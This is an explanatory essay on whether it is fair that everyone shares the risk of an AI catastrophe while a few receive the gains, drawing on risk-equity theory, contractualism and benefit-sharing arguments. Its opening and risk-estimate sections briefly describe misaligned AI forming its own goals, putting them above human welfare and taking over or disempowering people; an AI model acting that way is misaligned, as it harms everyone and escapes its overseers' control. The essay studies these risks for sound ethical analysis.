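# Equal Exposure to AI Catastrophe and Unequal Shares of the Gains

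## How everyone can share a risk while a few receive the gains

An AI catastrophe is an event, caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI), that kills or disempowers most or all people. Many AI researchers and the heads of some companies that build the most capable systems think such an event is possible. These companies also hope for very large gains from AI, much of which may go to them, their investors and rich countries. The risk extends to people who have no part in building AI or in its gains, including people who have never used it. Philosophers were debating when one person may put another at risk long before the question was asked about AI.

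In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Häggström outlines why the danger should be taken seriously. Engineers could fairly soon build a machine that far exceeds humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world. Häggström considers the timing much more debatable than the possibility. Unless developers solve alignment, which means giving the machine goals that fit human values, it may form other goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes another route to catastrophe, in which people use AI to design biological weapons or cripple critical infrastructure.

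### Why the danger would reach everyone alike

Most industrial dangers are local. When a chemical plant explodes, it mainly kills its workers and people who live nearby, and a leaking waste site poisons the wells around it. Someone a thousand kilometres away faces almost no risk but may still buy the plant's products or own its shares. Disputes about fairness are therefore often about where to put such sites.

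Exposure is a person's probability of being harmed in an AI catastrophe, and equal exposure means that this probability is the same for everyone. If an AI killed everyone, exposure would be roughly the same for an investor in San Francisco as for a farmer in Malawi, because there would be nowhere safe to move to.

The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is one earlier case that comes close. Before the test, physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, could not quite rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that three of them studied the question and found ignition very unlikely, but added that further work was "highly desirable". The project went ahead anyway. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know it then, and they took the risk on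 behalf of everyone alive.

A risk that falls on eight billion people alike is about as even as a risk can get, but people differ in whether they chose it and whether they profit if nothing goes wrong. Equal exposure, taken alone, seems to be a merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes a choice between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. Spreading the risk kills slightly more people on average, 1 rather than 0.9, yet many people would spread it because they think it unfair to put so much danger on one person.

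### Who decides, who gains and who bears the risk

Any risky project has people who decide on it, people who gain from it and people who bear its risk. A lone climber is all three. On the roads these groups overlap a good deal, since most people whom a car might hit also drive or ride in one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a reciprocal exchange in which each person may endanger the other by driving. But few of the people whom advanced AI endangers could build a system of their own and endanger its developers in return.

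Decisions about AI lie mostly with the leaders of a few companies and the governments that could stop them. Häggström compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to try to jump the gap in an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, but with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström writes that Altman, unlike the driver, has asked very few of his eight billion fellow humans, or perhaps none.

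Even AI researchers as a group do not have the power to decide. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of those surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Company leaders describe themselves as caught in a race. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), they are going "full speed ahead" while asking for regulation or a global pause. Critics quoted in the article suspect hype meant to raise valuations and invite rules that favour the dominant firms.

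The gains go first to the owners and employees of AI companies. Axios put the possible value of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, at $2 trillion when it sells shares to the public. Hundreds of millions of people also benefit from a useful product, though a chatbot user gains far less than a founding shareholder.

The people who make decisions at AI companies bear the risk too. The owner of a chemical plant can live far upwind of it, but the head of an AI company could not escape an extinction by living somewhere else. This gives the people in charge a personal reason for caution, but their incentives still differ from everyone else's because they also stand to gain far more than most. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", which include the lives of the people running those companies.

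*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on the judgements of 272 experts, offers some evidence that in AI more generally, the people most in danger are not those with the most power. The experts considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies the most responsible for addressing them. However, most of the 24 kinds of risk in the study are well short of extinction, so the finding supports a split between these roles but provides little evidence about equal exposure.

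### A driver, three passengers and a bonus

Suppose a driver is taking three passengers to an airport, and the driver's employer pays a $500 bonus for arriving before six. To get the bonus, the driver has to speed, which adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash that kills all four people. The passengers have plenty of time before their flights, so they gain nothing by arriving early. Suppose also that each of the four would want at least $100 to accept that much extra danger.

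All four have equal exposure but unequal packages. A package is the combination of risks and benefits that one person receives from a risky project. The driver gets the extra danger and the bonus, while each passenger gets only the danger.

Net prospects are a person's expected benefit from the project minus their expected loss. In symbols, if *p* is the added probability of the crash, *B* what the person gains when the trip goes well and *L* the size of the loss in a crash, then

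net prospects = (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*.

The driver's net prospects come to about $500 − $100, or plus $400. Each passenger's come to minus $100. If the driver promised to split the bonus four ways, everyone would receive $125 and have net prospects of about plus $25. This would change who gets the money but not the danger.

These sums depend on a baseline, the alternative with which a person's prospects are compared. Here it was the same trip at a normal speed. But suppose that if the driver refused to speed, the employer would bring in another who would speed just as much. Compared with that alternative, the passengers lose nothing by the first driver's choice, since they would run the same risk anyway, though they still lose $100 each compared with a normal trip. In the case of AI, the baseline might be a world without advanced AI, a world in which it comes later, or a world in which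 someone else builds the same system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, has explained his part in the race by the belief that it would happen without him. If that belief is right, his taking part may add little to anyone's danger, but the race as a whole still adds a lot.

The timing of the judgement also matters. An ex ante judgement is based on people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while an ex post judgement is based on what happened to them. Ex ante, the passengers have a poor deal. Ex post, if the van arrives safely, the driver is $500 richer and the passengers are no worse off. If it crashes, all four die and nobody receives the bonus.

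AI has the same odd structure. Extinction would leave no inequality, because the shareholders would be dead too. If AI turns out well, there may be great inequality but no victims of a catastrophe. So anyone who complains that some people ran a risk for the benefit of others has to consider the prospects those people faced, or at least remember them once the danger has passed. Judging by prospects is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a very heavy transport that safely crosses an unreinforced bridge despite a 50% chance of collapse. Someone who judges only by the result must call the decision to cross right, which most people would not accept.

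### How large informed people think the risk is

Nobody has measured the probability of an AI catastrophe, and informed people give very different figures. One of the best-known recent estimates came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that he personally puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, but considers the risk from current models low. According to Nairobi Law Monthly, he worries that AI may soon begin to develop and improve itself.

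METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based on that report alone. METR had access to much more of the company's data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again found the catastrophic risk low in November, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If the models are safe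 mostly because they cannot yet do enough harm, a low risk today is consistent with a much higher estimate for the next ten years.

Other estimates range widely above and below Hubinger's. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the risk of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026); a minority with high estimates pulls the mean up. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of the highest personal estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50% over an unspecified period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

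Not all such figures refer to the same event, so the disagreement is hard to measure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides extinction.

Some people doubt that the figures mean anything. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign". She points out that forecasts of rain and plane crashes rest on long records, while there is no record of extinctions by AI. In a forecasting exercise in late 2022 with 169 participants, answers for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group, and the highest group median was 4.75%. Shendruk is right that nobody should rely on the difference between 8% and 12%. But a lack of data is not evidence that the risk is small, and the question of fairness arises at any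 probability that is not negligible. Häggström would let a driver attempt a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, as presumably would everyone else, but hardly anyone who worries about AI thinks the risk is that low.

### Where equal exposure stops being a good assumption

The assumption that everyone has the same probability of harm holds best for extinction, but even then it is only approximate. A ninety-year-old may well die of something else before an AI catastrophe that is eight years away, and so is less likely than a child to die in it.

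The assumption of equal exposure gets weaker as the disaster gets smaller. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and says that "most people could die" as a result. If some people live through it, money, shelter or a remote home may well affect who survives. Disempowerment could also be uneven, for instance if the systems' owners keep some influence over them after everyone else has lost theirs.

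*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe, harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For 18 of the 24 kinds of risk, the experts gave at least a 10% probability of such harm within five years if current trends continue. A million deaths is about one person in eight thousand worldwide, and a person's chance of dying in a disaster of that size would depend on where they live, what work they do and how good the nearest hospital is. In many such cases poorer people would probably be more exposed as well as less likely to gain. Assuming equal exposure is in that respect generous to AI developers, because it leaves out one way in which the arrangement could be unfair.

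### The question and the points in dispute

Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone and everyone is equally exposed to it. Can it be fair to impose that risk if a few people receive most of the gains and others may receive almost nothing, like the village girl in an example by Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn?

People who answer this question differently disagree first about what fairness requires. It might apply to shares of risk and shares of benefit separately, or to each person's whole package, or it might depend more on whether anyone agreed to the risk. They also disagree about what each person can expect on balance, which depends on the probability of catastrophe, the baseline, and what that person has to gain or lose. Who will gain, and how much, is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is still coming in. Finally, they disagree about whether sharing the gains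 with everyone would make the risk fair or only compensate them for a danger that nobody had the right to impose.

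## The view that risks and gains are separate questions of fairness

People who hold the separate-questions view judge whether the risks of AI are shared fairly independently of whether the benefits are. In their view, a few people owning the AI companies has no bearing on whether the risk is shared fairly. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, nobody can complain of bearing more than their share of the danger. Complaints about who owns the companies seem to be about money and power, and people could make them just as well if AI were perfectly safe.

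This view matches how risk is often assessed. An engineer designing flood defences needs to know who might drown, but usually has no reason to ask who will profit from the new harbour. Many safety regulators work similarly. Since about 1980, economists and decision analysts have also developed a mathematical theory of fair risk that mostly leaves out benefits.

### Measuring how evenly a risk falls

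The theory began with Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Analysts commonly compared policies by the average risk per person or the expected number of deaths. Keeney pointed out that neither figure depends on how evenly the risk is spread.

*Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2008) illustrates the idea with levees, which are banks that hold back floodwater. A city could build a levee that makes one neighbourhood safe and leaves the rest unprotected, or a longer system that lowers the risk everywhere without removing it. Many people would prefer the longer system, even if both saved the same number of lives on average.

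In a second example of theirs, two cities have fifty residents each, and there is a 20% chance that a hurricane will destroy one of them, with equal odds for each. If the government spends its whole emergency budget on city A, the residents of A face no risk and those of B face 10%. If it splits the budget, everyone faces 5%. Either way there is a 10% chance that fifty people die, or five deaths on average, so the plans differ only in who bears the risk.

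Inequality measures from economics can express that difference. The best known is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it. *Risk Equity* (Adler, 2008) describes how it could be applied to probabilities of death instead. Protecting only city A gives a Gini of 0.5, because half the people carry all the risk. Splitting the budget gives 0, because everyone then faces the same risk.

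If an AI catastrophe has probability *p* and would kill everyone, each person's risk is *p*, so the Gini is 0, the score for perfect equality. This is true whether *p* is 1% or 90%. The formula has no term for benefits, so the result is also the same whether all the AI industry's profits go to a single shareholder or are divided among eight billion people.

Extinction is also even by other measures. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, separate ex ante equity from ex post equity. Splitting the hurricane budget is even ex ante, because everyone has the same chance of dying, but uneven ex post if the storm destroys one city and spares the other. Extinction is even both ex ante and ex post. Gajdos and colleagues add a third concern, how many others each person would die with, because few people want to die alone. In an extinction, this number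 is also the same for everyone.

### An even risk can still be too large

None of this makes the risk acceptable. *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* (Sarin 1985) combines measures of evenness with the number of possible deaths, and extinction is the worst possible outcome on the second measure.

Keeney showed that preferring an even spread of risk conflicts with avoiding larger disasters. If one person has a 20% risk of death and another has none, at most one of them can die. If each has an independent 10% risk instead, the expected number of deaths is still 0.2, but there is a 1% chance that both die. The chance that nobody dies also rises, from 80% to 81%. Anyone who always prefers the even split must therefore accept some chance of a bigger disaster in return for a better chance of none.

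Most people may care more about avoiding catastrophe than about spreading risk. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of *N* with an independent 1/*N* risk of death for each member. The expected loss is one life in both cases. Their results suggest that a majority leaned towards avoiding catastrophe.

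A lifeboat example from Gajdos and colleagues comes closer to the case of AI. Four passengers are on a sinking ship whose lifeboat holds two. They can draw lots for the seats, so that exactly two die, or all four can climb in, with a 50% chance that the boat sinks and kills them all. Under either plan, each passenger has a 50% chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is two. Someone who wants above all to avoid a catastrophe would draw lots, while someone who values a common fate would fill the boat. Developing advanced AI resembles filling the boat, except that the people on board have not agreed to it.

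Regulators generally cap each person's risk rather than measure how evenly risk is spread. The TU Delft textbook *Safety Standards* describes such limits as a minimum level of safety for every individual. According to Adler, the US Environmental Protection Agency required the clean-up of an abandoned waste site if it added more than 1 in 10,000 to the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person. The Dutch Delta Programme sets a similar limit for floods, under which the risk of dying in a flood must not exceed 1 in 100,000 a year for anyone behind the dikes by 2050. About 80% of the roughly nine million people behind the main defences already had this basic level of protection in 2020. Places where a flood would kill many people or do great economic damage get more protection.

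Advanced AI would fail a test like that. AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment is 5%. Even spread over a century, that is about 1 in 2,000 a year, fifty times the Dutch ceiling. So a person who keeps risks and gains apart could oppose developing advanced AI because it is too dangerous, without asking who profits from it.

### Reasons for keeping two accounts

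One reason to treat risks and gains separately is that life and money are hard to compare, and attempts to compare them can disadvantage the poor. Cost-benefit analysis, the usual economic method for judging safety rules, converts a change in risk into dollars. Adler's later book *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025) explains that it does this by multiplying the change by a person's "value of statistical life". An investor who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death has a value of $10 million, while a farmer who could spare only $10 for the same protection has a value of $100,000. If analysts use these personal values, the farmer's safety counts for a hundredth as much as the investor's. If they assess risk separately from money, a 1% chance of death counts equally for both.

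But this may be an objection to using dollars rather than to comparing life with money. Adler puts longevity, health and income on a single scale of how well a person's whole life goes. He also gives extra weight to people whose lives go worse, so a low income need not count against the farmer. The method requires judging how much income a year of life is worth, and people will disagree about that. Still, leaving out income and health also causes problems. Adler's earlier article describes an overweight, inactive man in his fifties with a high income. He may die fairly young and still have better life prospects than someone poor or chronically ill who will live longer. If fairness depended only on the risk of death, the rich man would have the stronger claim to help.

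Taxation is another reason to treat risks and gains separately. A government that thinks factory owners are too rich can tax them without rewriting the rules on boiler explosions. This approach is sensible within one country, but it works much less well for AI, because the danger is global and taxes are mostly national. Malawi cannot tax the shareholders of a company in San Francisco, however much risk the company creates for Malawians.

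The most practical reason to separate the two questions is that risks are easier to estimate than gains. The Dutch authorities can estimate how deep the water would be in each street if a dike failed. They would find it much harder to set a limit on each resident's risk according to that person's income, property and stake in the local economy, and few residents would want them to try. With AI the problem is worse, because nobody yet knows who will gain or by how much, and decisions about how much danger to allow cannot wait until someone does.

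These are good reasons for regulators to assess risks and gains separately, but weaker reasons to think that fairness itself has two parts. The founders of the theory did not claim that it does. Keeney compared policies on the condition that other things were equal, "such as the benefits to individuals in society". Gajdos and colleagues assume a society whose members differ in no relevant way except their exposure to risk. The original worry was about mismatched risks and gains. Keeney's *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980) opens with projects such as power plants, where a small group often bears the risk and a different group gets the benefits. Peter Fishburn and Rakesh Sarin later brought benefits back into the theory by pairing each person's benefit with their risk. The benefits of AI may be very unequal. If they are, Keeney's condition does not hold, and the perfect score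 for equal exposure measures only part of fairness.

### A claim to the gains that does not depend on the risk

Someone who treats risks and gains as separate questions of fairness still has to judge how the gains are shared, and may judge it harshly. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) set out how in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. Iason Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, a leading AI company. The paper begins with the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in seventeenth-century London who invented obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died in births that the forceps could have made safer. Volvo, by contrast, let every other carmaker use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

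Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from technologies that could transform the world and do enormous good. They think an opportunity to benefit is not enough. For example, a person without electricity gets nothing from a free chatbot. They offer five arguments and think the case rests on all of them together, since each has gaps.

The argument from human rights starts with the Universal Declaration of 1948, which includes a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". People need certain technologies to secure food, health and education. States have the first duty to help, but if they fail, the duty can pass to whoever is best able to act, which may be the company that controls the technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that most uses of AI are not yet necessary in this sense. The claim also ends once people's basic needs are met,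 so it could not entitle a comfortable Belgian teacher to a share in the profits of AI.

Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such cap. Most people accept that someone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. One objection is that building advanced AI costs a great deal. The reply is that the cost is small relative to what the world could gain. The two philosophers acknowledge that this will not persuade those who think there is a limit to the absolute size of the sacrifice anyone can be morally required to make.

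Another argument concerns where people are born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and no child chooses where to be born. If it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, those who control a powerful technology have a reason to use it to narrow the gap. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer the objection that governments could transfer money instead by saying that transfers on the necessary scale are not happening. This also counts against leaving the matter to the tax system. They say less in reply to critics who agree that inequality at birth is unfair but deny that this alone gives anyone a duty.

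The argument from shared knowledge is more specific to inventors. AI developers rely on centuries of mathematics and science, and on schools, power grids, mines and public data that other people maintain today. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people who passively receive a public good generally owe nothing for it, but AI companies actively collect human knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. It is harder to show that everyone has contributed, including small children and people on remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody could trace all the contributions, so the best practical course is to benefit everyone. This supports a simple rule, but it does not show that the islanders have contributed anything. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that a fully universal claim might also depend on humanity owning natural resources in common.

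Their last argument is about global institutions. Powerful states enforce the rules of world trade and finance, which shape people's lives whether or not they agree to them. Some of these rules are unjust, such as those that protect industries in rich countries while destabilising poorer economies. Companies that benefit from this system share a responsibility to fix it, and technology gives them an unusually strong means of doing so.

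Danger appears in none of the five arguments, and all of them would apply to a perfectly safe AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh include the imposition of risk only in a list of further grounds, where they remark without elaborating that developers may owe payment to the people they expose. Their case suits the separate-questions view well, though they do not say that risk is irrelevant. Anyone who accepts their case can call the risk of AI perfectly even and the distribution of the gains seriously unjust.

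These five grounds leave out exposure to the risk. Suppose one country were immune to an AI catastrophe. On these grounds, its citizens would have the same claim to the gains as equally poor people elsewhere who might die. Many people would think those in danger had a stronger claim. If they are right, being in danger strengthens a claim to the gains, and risks and gains are not fully separate questions of fairness.

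### What the innovator may keep

Everyone can have a claim to share in the gains without having a claim to an equal share. Inventors put in effort, skill and money, and often take financial risks. The article of the Universal Declaration that gives everyone a share in science also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept all this. Major contributors may deserve larger returns, and without some reward there might be fewer inventions to share.

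They reject a right to exclusive benefit. A person may own their labour, but ownership of an invention also requires everyone else to refrain from using it. Someone who claims exclusive ownership has to explain how one person's work can create that duty for billions of others, especially when many of them helped make the work possible or have urgent needs that the invention could meet.

So a founding shareholder could fairly end up much richer than a farmer in Malawi, as long as the farmer also receives something significant. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not say how much that is. They think it depends on such things as the size of the gains, unmet needs and what governments are already doing, and they favour no single scheme for sharing the gains. An AI company might therefore say that cheap access to its products is enough, while its critics demand a large part of its profits, and both could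 appeal to the same principle.

### Equal danger for no purpose

The risk account also has problems. Suppose that one town has a 3% risk of a deadly flood and its neighbour has a 1% risk. Removing flood defences from the safer town until its risk was also 3% would equalise the risks but make nobody safer. Similarly, destroying the only shelter in which a few people could survive an AI catastrophe would make exposure more equal, but few people would call that an improvement.

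Defenders can reply that evenness is only one consideration. Measures like Sarin's also count deaths, so the extra danger weighs against the change. How much depends on the weights, and some people accept slightly more expected deaths for a fairer spread. A ceiling on risk avoids the problem, because reducing the protection of people who are already safe never helps to meet it. Viscusi, in *Risk Equity*, would equalise the cost of saving a life across policies instead of equalising levels of risk. If one safety programme spends $50 million for each life it saves and another spends $1 million, moving money to the cheaper one saves more people. On any of these replies, even perfectly equal exposure is at most a modest merit and does little to justify the risk of AI.

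A harder problem is that neither account explains why an imposed risk needs a benefit. Imagine a machine that has a 1% chance of killing everyone and otherwise does nothing. The risk is even, and there are no gains to divide unfairly, yet switching the machine on would be monstrous. Counting the expected deaths from the risk ranks switching it on below leaving it off, but it also ranks every risky project below doing nothing, including a vaccination campaign whose rare side effects kill people who would otherwise have lived. Distinguishing the campaign from the machine requires considering what each risk is meant to achieve.

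The philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm has proposed a two-step procedure that would deal with this. The first step is to justify the particular activity, given the size of the risk and how widely it spreads. The pointless machine fails this step. If the activity is justified, the second step is to consider any people or groups left with a higher risk than others, and try to even out the unfairness through a combination of consent, precaution and compensation.

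British regulators follow a rule that resembles the first step. *Reducing risks, protecting people*, the 2001 decision-making framework of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), requires the agency to consider banning an activity whose benefits cannot justify its risks. HSE is moving part of the framework to its website and, according to its guidelines for inspectors, does not intend to change the principles.

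The second step fits a chemical plant well. Its neighbours face more danger than other people, so the owners can seek their agreement, install better valves and pay them. Even there, payment may not be enough. In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm reports the dominant view that compensation does not fully repair a moral wrong unless an apology or punishment comes with it. With AI, the second step has almost no use, because everyone is equally exposed and no group has a higher risk to even out, so nearly everything depends on whether the activity passes the first step.

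That step brings the gains back in, so it matters whose gains count. The speeding driver in the earlier example would earn a $500 bonus by speeding, and each of the four people in the car counts the danger as a $100 loss. The total gain exceeds the total loss by about $100, so the trip passes if the first step only compares totals. The three passengers would still object that they are risking their lives for someone else's bonus. Taking that objection seriously means looking at what each passenger gets in return for the danger, which is the comparison the separate-questions view was meant to avoid.

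## The view that everyone exposed must expect to gain

The three passengers in the speeding van can complain that the driver's choice worsens their prospects and gives them nothing in return. The mutual advantage test generalizes this complaint by counting a risk as fair only if everyone exposed to it can expect to gain from it on balance. The speeding trip fails the test, but it would pass if the driver split the bonus with the passengers. The pointless machine also fails, while the vaccination campaign passes if it lowers each person's overall chance of dying.

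Medicine already has a similar rule for clinical trials, where the expected benefit to each patient must usually outweigh the risk to that patient. Analysts who assess factories and power stations usually compare the total benefits to everyone with the total risks instead. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. The country gains more from the factory than it loses in health, so the totals favour it, but the neighbours bear the whole health risk and receive a much smaller share of the money.

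### A right against risk that can be overridden

An absolute right not to be put at risk would protect the neighbours, but it would also rule out almost all ordinary activity. Driving through a town slightly raises the residents' chance of being killed, and heating a house with coal slightly harms the lungs of everyone nearby. If people needed permission from everyone they put at risk, the result would be what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

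The right could be limited to risks above some threshold, such as one in a million, but traditional theories of rights give no reason to choose that threshold over one in a thousand. These theories have no such thresholds. As Nozick observed, they hold that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, however little the owner misses it.

Hansson's own solution is that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. An equitable system of risk-taking can override this right if the system includes the exposure and works to the advantage of the person exposed.

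Under this right, the factory's owner has to show that the pollution is acceptable, and the neighbours do not have to prove that it wrongs them. The owner also has to show an advantage to each neighbour, so a benefit to the Swedish economy is not enough. "Equitable" is the least precise of the conditions. At a minimum, it seems to exclude a system in which some people always impose the risks and others always bear them. Traffic law more or less meets this condition because it gives a pensioner and a government minister the same permission to drive and the same duty to stop at a red light.

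Few single acts would meet these conditions. Children gain nothing when a stranger drives past their school on the way to the dentist. But the rules that allow this trip also allow the school bus and the ambulance, and the children are better off with those rules. The philosopher Aaron James gives another reason to look at the whole practice in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). The risk of killing someone on one trip to the shop may be too small for the driver to consider, but a regulator, who can see thousands of such trips, may have to consider it when setting the rules.

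For AI, the system would be the whole competition to build the most capable models, including the governments that allow it. Whether this system works to the advantage of a farmer in Malawi depends on what the farmer receives. It looks less equitable than traffic law, because the farmer does not endanger AI developers in return. Hansson also remarks that it matters morally whether people who hope to earn a fortune risk their own lives or other people's, and AI developers risk both.

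### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, also considers people one at a time. Roughly, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that a reasonable objection must come from a single person's point of view, so many small complaints do not add up to a large one. Nor can anyone reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Suppose that killing Bob would spare ten million people a slight discomfort. Bob's objection is much stronger than that of any one of the ten million, so killing him is wrong.

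Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. Endörfer uses the example of ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so about ten will be hurt.

Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects. They permit air travel because a one in a million chance of losing an arm is a smaller burden than the loss to travellers if nobody could fly. Ex post contractualists consider the person who will eventually be hurt, even though nobody yet knows who it is. They see a strong reason to ban flights, because that person will lose an arm so that others can go on holiday.

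James recommends the ex ante version because the ex post version makes it hard to justify the risks of most public policy. Exempting ambulances from traffic rules, for example, puts everyone in slightly more danger of being run over, but everyone has a good chance of needing an ambulance one day. Korbinian Rüger argues the opposite in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, because he thinks the ex ante version has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept.

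Ex ante contractualism is similar to the mutual advantage test but differs from it. It permits air travel even though the people under the flight paths gain nothing from it and so have slightly negative net prospects. It does rule out imposing a serious risk on one person to give others small benefits, however many others there are. A factory could not expose a neighbour to a 5% chance of death so that a million customers could each save a dollar.

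It is also not always enough that everyone expects to gain. James mentions a compulsory lottery that selects people for medical experiments, in a world where nothing else would reliably bring advances that save millions of lives. Such a lottery might raise everyone's chance of survival. He thinks whether it is acceptable depends less on the probability of harm than on how much weight people's control over their own bodies should have. Critics who say that AI companies need people's consent make a similar point.

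### A girl who has never heard of AI

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) apply the idea of mutual advantage to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds a superintelligence, she shares the danger whether or not she takes part or agrees. They conclude that fairness requires her to receive "some commensurate portion of the benefits" if things turn out well.

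They aim to show how the prospect of superintelligence should shift the priorities of people with very different politics, without defending a particular theory of justice. They argue that anyone who gives fairness some weight should want AI development to include a reasonable degree of compensation or benefit sharing for everyone it endangers, which means at least every human alive when the dangerous transition happens. A person who gives fairness no weight could ignore the argument.

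From this case they derive the Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people whom others put at risk, based on the harm and its probability. This is especially important if nobody could fully compensate the victims after the event, for instance because they would be dead or the person responsible could not afford to pay. When a factory poisons a well, a court can usually make the owner pay afterwards. After an extinction there would be no court and nobody to pay, so the girl has to receive her compensation either in advance or later if the catastrophe does not happen.

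Bostrom and colleagues warn that careless use of the principle could inhibit useful risk-taking, including many kinds of experiment and innovation. For example, a laboratory might expect $5 million in profit from a line of research. The work would also bring $50 million in benefits to patients whom the laboratory cannot charge, and would create a danger that its neighbours would want $10 million to accept. The net gain to the world would be $45 million. But if the laboratory had to pay the neighbours and nobody paid it for helping the patients, it would lose $5 million and abandon the research.

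This is a reason to design the payments carefully, but not to leave the girl with nothing. If some of AI's free benefits reach her village, they count towards what she should receive. If all of them go to other people, those people or their governments could help pay her.

Ex ante contractualism might not let the girl veto the project. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, her risk of death is 50,000 times that of a person under the flight paths. A shareholder who would only be less rich under a ban probably has a weaker claim than hers, but someone who is already dying might have a stronger one. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that technology could free people from biological ageing not long after superintelligence arrives. If a patient would die within a few years without AI but had a 30% chance of living for decades with it, the patient would lose more from a ban than the girl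 would from the danger. The girl's claim would not get stronger if there were a billion girls like her, because contractualists do not add claims together.

She could still reject a principle that allowed the project and gave her nothing, because another principle would allow it and give her a share, improving her prospects while burdening others little. So ex ante contractualists could support benefit sharing even where they would not support banning the project.

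### The choice of baseline

Nozick held that a payment fully compensates people for an act if it leaves them no worse off than they would have been without the act. Applying this to AI requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, and Musk, for one, believes the race would go on without him.

Suppose five companies are racing to build superintelligence, and the chance of catastrophe is 5% whichever of them wins. If one withdraws, the other four carry on and the danger stays the same. Each company can truthfully tell the girl that its own project doesn't add to her risk, even though the five together give her a 5% chance of dying. A sixth company that would reduce the chance to 4% by winning could even claim to improve her prospects. If the baseline is a race among only its rivals, it would pass the mutual advantage test without giving her anything.

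That result is hard to accept. If a burglar takes only the television, knowing that another burglar was about to take both the television and the computer, the householder loses less than they otherwise would have. Few people would say that the householder was treated fairly.

We can avoid this result by judging the system rather than the single act, as Hansson proposes. The five companies, their investors and the governments that permit the race create the danger together, so the relevant comparison is with a world in which they do not create it. A right against exposure to risk supports the same comparison, since the girl has that right against all of them.

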